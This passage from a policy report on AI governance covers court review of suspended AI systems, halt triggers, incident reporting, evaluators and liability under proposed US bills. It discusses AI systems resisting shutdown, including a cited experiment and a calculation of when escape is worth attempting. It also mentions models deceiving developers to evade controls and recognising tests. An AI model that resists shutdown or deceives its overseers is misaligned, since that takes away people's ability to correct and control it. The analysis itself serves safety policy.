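The board could also decide wrongly, especially if the suspended system took part in its own hearing. Alexander and Simon suggest that the system could sometimes do so in a secure virtual environment. 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts Harari's warning that AI systems, unlike animals, could argue very persuasively for their own rights and manipulate the debate. The board could reduce this danger by relying on records and the representative rather than hearing from the system directly. But the representative and some of the board might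 also be AIs.

### Suspensions that never end

Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. Periodic review is supposed to prevent this, but the reviewing officials would have reason to be cautious. If they restored a system that then killed someone, they would be blamed, whereas few people would notice if a harmless system stayed off for ten years. The public also might not want to pay for storage and hearings. The Future of Life Institute cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

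An automatic release date would solve this problem but create a worse one, because it could require a court to free a system that was still dangerous. Alexander and Simon suggest that the law could require the government to spend a certain amount each year on research into making suspended systems safe. This would help only if the research succeeded. A law could at least guarantee publicly funded storage, so that a suspended system would not be lost if its developer went bankrupt.

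### Would a dangerous system accept the court?

Safety researchers worry more about whether a capable AI system would let people switch it off than about whether people would have legal permission to do so, as Alexander and Simon point out. They argue that rights would help, because a system that expects to be switched back on has less reason to resist.

Suppose that a system cares only about continuing its work and that people will delete it if it resists and fails. If being switched off also means deletion, the system gains nothing by complying, so even a 5% chance of escape makes resistance worthwhile. If it has a 60% chance of being restored after a hearing, it should accept suspension unless its chance of escaping is above 60%. Trade would strengthen this incentive by giving the system more to gain from being restored.

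The incentive is strongest for harmless systems. If hearings are right 95% of the time, a harmless system has a 95% chance of being restored, while a dangerous one has only a 5% chance. A dangerous system could be retrained and restored later, but it might no longer have the goals it wanted to protect. It therefore has less to gain from a hearing as the court becomes more accurate. A guarantee of continued existence would still appeal to a system that cared more about surviving than about keeping its present goals.

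Alexander and Simon cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which unfinished tasks led some AI models to resist shutdown. These models resisted even though they had no rights, while Suleyman fears that systems would resist more if they believed they had rights. The experiment doesn't show that rights would have helped, since a promise of later restoration gives a system little reason to accept shutdown if its goal is to finish its task now. Nobody has tested whether a credible legal guarantee changes this behaviour.

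If a system rejects the court, people have to stop it by force, whether or not it has rights. The law should allow this without a prior hearing. Alexander and Simon compare stopping such a system to defusing a minefield in a hailstorm, which is much harder than detaining a suspect who cooperates. A government that relied on their procedure would still need an off-switch that worked even if the system resisted.

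### Two related proposals

Before any such hearing, somebody has to decide whether the AI system is a person. In an earlier paper with Frédéric Pinard, Alexander and colleagues propose giving some future systems a "legal identity", the status that a birth certificate gives a human. This identity would automatically bring basic rights, including due process and freedom from slavery. They argue mainly that the law will become incoherent if it treats very human-like systems as objects. For example, people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which they can't do if it is an object.

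Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* argues that a corporate form would avoid some of these problems but fit AI poorly, because corporations exist to spread risk across a group of people. A corporate form does have the advantage that a government can undo it. A legal identity is supposed to be permanent, so a government that granted one by mistake would have to keep respecting the system's rights or break its own rules. This makes legal identity a poor choice for an early experiment.

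In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose using courts mainly to protect humans from AI. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference. An AI system's behaviour would be acceptable only if a special adjudication system would judge that it respected these rights. Developers would train AI systems to predict those judgments and reject any plan that would be judged to violate these rights, so that few cases reached the adjudicators.

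Under this scheme, the delivery agent would have considered how the adjudicators would view its use of the port's password, and stayed out if it expected them to disapprove. That is prevention, whereas Alexander and Simon's procedure mostly limits the damage after something has gone wrong. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave room for the rights of digital minds, so one institution could both rule on what AI systems may do to people and review suspensions of those systems.

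Bajgar and Horenovsky say their proposal is only a partial solution and would need other safety precautions. Like law-following AI, the proposal might not stop a system that misunderstood its own situation.

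## What must a regulator decide when combining these measures?

A regulator must decide how to combine tools such as budgets, safety standards, inspections and liability. As of December 2026, some of these decisions are before the US Congress in three major bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law.

### The three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

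| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Prevention | Independent organisations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations evaluate it | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal or external use; models must meet government standards |
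| Resilience | Incident reports, in the July version | Hashim and colleagues describe no measure | Emergency halting orders |
| Liability | In a separate bill, the CLAIM Act | Hashim and colleagues describe no measure | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and has since revised it. The original version based developers' duties, including audits and incident reports, on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on those subjects, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined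 it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

All three are mainly prevention bills. An emergency order counts as resilience when it stops a system that is already doing harm, but no provision in Hashim and colleagues' comparison would pay for a hospital's backups or a city's emergency exercises. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the Commerce Department doesn't run hospitals, but passing one of the bills would settle only part of how to combine prevention and resilience.

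Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. By then, if open-weight models stay no more than twelve months behind the most advanced ones, anyone could download a model as capable as the best one that existed when the act passed.

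### Who sets the split?

A legislature could fix the shares of money for prevention and resilience by law, a single office could manage both budgets, or each department could ask for its own money. Fixed shares stop a government from cutting resilience in a year without incidents, but they go out of date. A single office can compare the value of spending another dollar on testing models with spending it on hospital backups, though it may favour whatever its staff understand best. Separate budgets make good use of what each department knows, but nobody makes that comparison.

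The legislature could compromise by guaranteeing prevention and resilience a minimum share each and letting an office allocate the rest. In the first worked example, the expected loss stayed within 10% of its lowest value as long as resilience got between about 25% and 55% of the budget, so a law that guaranteed each side a quarter would have left room for the best split. The same guarantee would work badly for threats where most of the damage is permanent.

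The research priorities in the Singapore Consensus also suggest that a regulator should decide the split between prevention and resilience separately for each threat. Bengio and colleagues list the priorities by policy area, and the table sorts a selection of them into the two categories.

| Threat | Mainly prevention | Mainly resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability; deliberately retraining open models for harm, to see what attackers could do with them | AI tools that favour defenders; faster patching; shared reporting of serious incidents |
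| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker; training data without weapons knowledge | Worldwide screening of DNA orders |
| AI agents in the economy | Sandboxes that contain agents' mistakes; defences against hidden instructions that hijack agents | Ways to identify agents and trace their actions |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model recognises them | Ways for authorities to see how companies use their most capable models internally |

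These are research priorities and don't show how a budget should be divided. In the last column, the entry for loss of control is about noticing a problem rather than recovering from it, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that recovery may be impossible in the worst cases.

National governments have some experience of organising resilience across society. Jackson suggests a programme modelled on Cold War civil defence, with public education, technical assistance for companies, and clear rules on liability and insurance. But civil defence was only a small part of US Cold War strategy, so a programme like this would probably need a protected budget.

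### What evidence should move the money?

A failure of prevention doesn't by itself show whether the next dollar should go to prevention or to resilience. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured test network in all 12 attempts, which suggested that another dollar spent on keeping intruders out would buy less than before. That favours detection and recovery. But when a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access, the fault looked cheap to fix and the possible harm was large, which favours prevention.

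A period without incidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a regulator thinks that serious incidents happen at random, either once or twice a year on average, and considers the two rates equally likely. The chance of a year with no incidents is 37% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. After one such year, the regulator should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 73%, which gives little reason to close a programme.

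A rising count can mislead in the other direction, because companies that search their records find more incidents. Anthropic found its own cases this way. A regulator should therefore ask how many records each company searched, as well as how many incidents it found.

Exercises give quicker evidence about resilience. A hospital can disconnect its main systems and time how long its staff take to restore records from offline copies. The regulator could announce in advance that, for example, money will move from prevention to recovery if a third of hospitals take more than three days. A rule like this makes a bad result harder to explain away, though hospitals may then practise for the exercise and neglect what it doesn't cover.

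Sometimes the evidence favours enforcement over new spending on prevention or resilience. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked the incentives to use them. If so, a regulator may reduce risk more by inspecting companies than by funding another safety technique.

### What triggers a halt?

A restriction can start when a model reaches a certain capability, when something goes wrong, when a large enough harm is expected, or when progress is too fast. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best examples of the first two triggers.

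In August, OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, and the company paused some of its work for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

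The August pause shows that a capability trigger can work before the capability has caused any harm. But a company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising its policy, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled that promise back in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause.

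*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication makes it easier to see when a developer breaks its commitments, but the developer still sets the threshold. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for the government to set binding standards instead.

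A trigger based on the size of the harm keeps officials from stopping a model over a minor fault. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The risk of such large harm would also be difficult to prove. The 2026 test incidents did nowhere near $1 billion of damage, so an official would have to argue from small incidents that a huge one was coming.

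The SAFE AI Act would add a trigger based on speed. The regulator could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing the models, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. But the regulator would need to measure growth to enforce a limit on it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to develop even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research.

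As with the delivery agent, a pause can be worthwhile even if the model is probably harmless. A two-week pause that costs $500 million and would prevent a $50 billion disaster is worth the expense if the disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening, though officials can't measure so small a chance precisely.

### Who can stop a system, and who can restart it?

OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a training or evaluation job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The fastest break-in on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network took over five hours, so an operator who noticed it halfway through could have stopped it well before it finished. Noticing an incident takes longer than halting it, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its incidents. The halt system also cannot stop a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

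Local officials may lack either the authority or the means to stop an AI system. Jackson gives the example of a data centre hosting an agent that is disrupting a city's infrastructure. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who may cut the data centre's power or internet connection. Even with clear authority, responders might not work out in time what to shut down. Jackson recommends that state and local governments check their powers now and prepare with the AI companies in their area.

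Overlapping powers are also a problem. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If Congress passed both that bill and the SAFE AI Act, two departments could stop the same model. Congress would have to specify whose permission the company needed to restart it.

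OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses. It knew its systems better than anyone else, but it lost money every day they were off. A regulator is more independent but has reason to be too cautious, as do the officials reviewing a suspended AI person.

A law could deal with both incentives by making a short order easy to issue and harder to extend. For example, one official could stop a model for 14 days, which would have covered either of OpenAI's pauses. A panel would have to approve anything longer, and would lift the order once the company presented a convincing safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in the autumn and now requires a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

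A company could still write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous model. The panel would need its own experts to look for gaps, especially if the evidence came from tests that the model might have recognised.

### Who pays for public defences?

Developers already pay for much of the prevention inside their own companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one example of the expense. It is harder to decide who should pay for resilience at hospitals, schools and water companies, because they neither build the models nor earn money from selling them.

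Companies could pay for their own protection, but many would spend too little, even if they understood the risk. Suppose ten connected companies each have a 5% chance a year of letting in a rogue agent, which would then cost all ten of them $10 million each. Each can remove its own 5% risk for $600,000. If only one company does so, the chance that an agent gets in falls from 40.1% to 37.0%. This reduces that company's expected loss by about $315,000, less than it spent, although it reduces the ten companies' combined expected loss by about $3.15 million. Even if the other nine were already safe, removing the last 5% risk would save the company only $500,000 on average.

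If all ten paid, each would spend $600,000 to avoid an expected loss of about $4 million. Jackson describes the same problem, drawing on research after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when businesses had reason not to invest in protection because a less protected neighbour could still expose them. The companies can agree to act together, or a government can require the protection or subsidise it.

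| Who pays | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The protected organisation | It knows its own systems | It ignores the benefit to others, and may not have the money |
| Taxpayers | Small hospitals and towns get help too | Developers may take less care if the public covers the damage |
| AI developers, through a levy | Those who profit from the risk contribute | A developer that gives its model away has little revenue to tax |
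| Insurers | Premiums can reward good precautions | The largest losses may exceed what they can cover |

Anthropic's usage credits for Project Glasswing were a voluntary version of the third option. The project was short of people to repair flaws, so a levy paid in cash would probably be more useful than one paid in computing.

Governments have sometimes helped insurers cover the largest losses. After the 2001 attacks, many feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would share the cost of very large claims. Jackson notes that insurers are similarly unsure how to price AI risks. A public guarantee for AI would keep cover available, but the government should make it conditional on precautions to avoid subsidising carelessness.

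Individuals can sometimes protect themselves cheaply. Jackson suggests that anyone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account that it can't reach, so they can pay their bills if the agent empties the first.

### How should companies report incidents?

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These include incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives deadlines for these reports. Two US states have their own rules.

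| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
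| New York (RAISE Act) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

How a regulator defines a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe, but the term also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's 2026 test incidents involved neither physical injury nor concealment, so California law probably did not require the company to report them. They look closer to a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the EU code, although a company could dispute whether the code covers an accident during testing.

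According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an early federal draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June, did not require actual harm, so it could have covered more near misses. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, which might be the most useful warnings. A better definition would include both near misses and deception.

A reporting rule can also miss incidents because of where they happen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California and EU law, covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally. The 2026 accidents happened during tests, so a reporting rule should explicitly cover testing.

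A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. A 72-hour limit on reporting Anthropic's January break-in would have started only in August, when the company noticed it. A regulator would probably do more good by requiring companies to keep complete records of their riskiest tests and search them regularly than by shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

Fines, like punitive damages, could discourage such searches. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA. Bengio and colleagues also point to aviation, because competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data. An AI version could waive fines for promptly reported accidents but still let victims sue for compensation.

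Reports from outside the companies would also help. Jackson proposes a public reporting line for AI misbehaviour, based on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, but acknowledges that the tips from that campaign varied in accuracy and value. Customers who share a data centre could warn one another, since one misbehaving system might slow down the rest. Hospitals could use such a warning to start protecting themselves before anyone knew whether a person or an AI system was behind an attack.

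### How do outside evaluators get in?

Independent evaluators currently get access by agreement with the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

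These agreements are better than testing a finished model from outside for a few days. But a company can decline to renew an evaluator's access, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to soften criticism. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors at every company. The White House has moved faster than Congress, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

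Someone still has to choose those auditors, and if companies do, they can look for a lenient one. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act hope that competition will improve quality instead. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, as wanting a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". This could work for common failures, where a verifier quickly builds a record. The argument is much less convincing for catastrophes, because a careless verifier might approve models for years before one went badly wrong.

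The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. Six evaluators at each of five laboratories would be only 30 people. The difficulty would be hiring skilled evaluators on government pay. The institute also warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as effective as the agency's ability to run them.

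Relying on a single evaluator would create a weakness shared across companies. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a certain kind of deception, they may miss it at both. A regulator could let METR continue and assign each company a second team that uses different methods.

More testing also creates more opportunities for accidents, as the 2026 incidents showed. A law that requires tests of dangerous abilities should therefore set standards for isolating the test environment and apply them to government evaluators too.

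### Where do disputes go?

A company that thinks a halt order is mistaken needs a way to appeal. An appeal panel inside the regulator would have technical expertise and could meet within days, but it would be judging its colleagues' decision. An ordinary court is more independent, though judges might struggle with the evidence and take months. The law could send the case to the panel first and guarantee a prompt court hearing afterwards. The model should stay off during the appeal if the government has credible evidence of serious danger.

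Injured people can sue developers in the ordinary courts. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give the victims in Weil's phishing example a much stronger claim against a developer, even if they could not prove it was careless. Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability as the backstop that creates consequences for breaching the other duties, but finds it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

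Lawsuits are a slow way to deal with thousands of small claims. Since the 1980s, the United States has instead compensated people for vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Specialised officials decide claims without asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. A similar fund could pay people who lose modest sums to AI agents, while large cases went to court. The fund would need a limit on payouts, because one catastrophe could empty it.

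An AI system can't bring a case itself today, so a regulator doesn't need a special forum for AI persons yet. The regulator can keep that option open by ordering companies to preserve the weights and memory of any system they suspend. This adds little burden, since investigators would want both as evidence anyway.

### An illustration: ransomware against hospitals

The table illustrates these decisions for one threat, AI-assisted ransomware attacks on hospitals. Its amounts and limits are invented, and it is not a recommendation. Most of the money goes to resilience because hospitals can recover from these attacks if they prepare, and because a halt order can't stop a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model.

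| Decision | Illustrative choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Split of $400 million a year | The law guarantees $100 million for each side. An office then gives prevention $120 million in total and resilience $240 million, and keeps $40 million in reserve | Attacks that silently corrupt the backups as well would favour prevention |
| Evidence | Hospitals restore their records in a surprise exercise twice a year. If a third need more than three days, the reserve pays for recovery staff | If nearly all of them recover within a day, the reserve goes to finding and patching flaws |
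| Halt | One official can order a developer to cut off accounts or stop a model that is helping a live attack. The order expires after 14 days | A developer that can block the attackers without stopping the model gets a narrower order |
| Restart | A panel can extend the order, and lifts it after accepting a safety case | If the attackers have switched to a model they run themselves, the order achieves nothing and should end |
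| Payment | Taxes cover small public hospitals. Large hospital groups pay half of their own costs, and developers pay to monitor their models | If developers reduce their own safeguards, the government adds a levy |
| Reporting | Hospitals and developers report attacks and near misses within 72 hours, with no fine for a prompt report | If reports are too numerous to read, minor ones go into a monthly summary |
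| Evaluators | The regulator assigns two teams with different methods. They test models against an isolated copy of a hospital network with staff defending it | If both teams keep missing the same attacks, the regulator replaces one |
| Disputes | A court reviews any halt order within seven days. Patients can sue, or claim small losses from a fund | If claims exceed the fund, the largest ones go to court |
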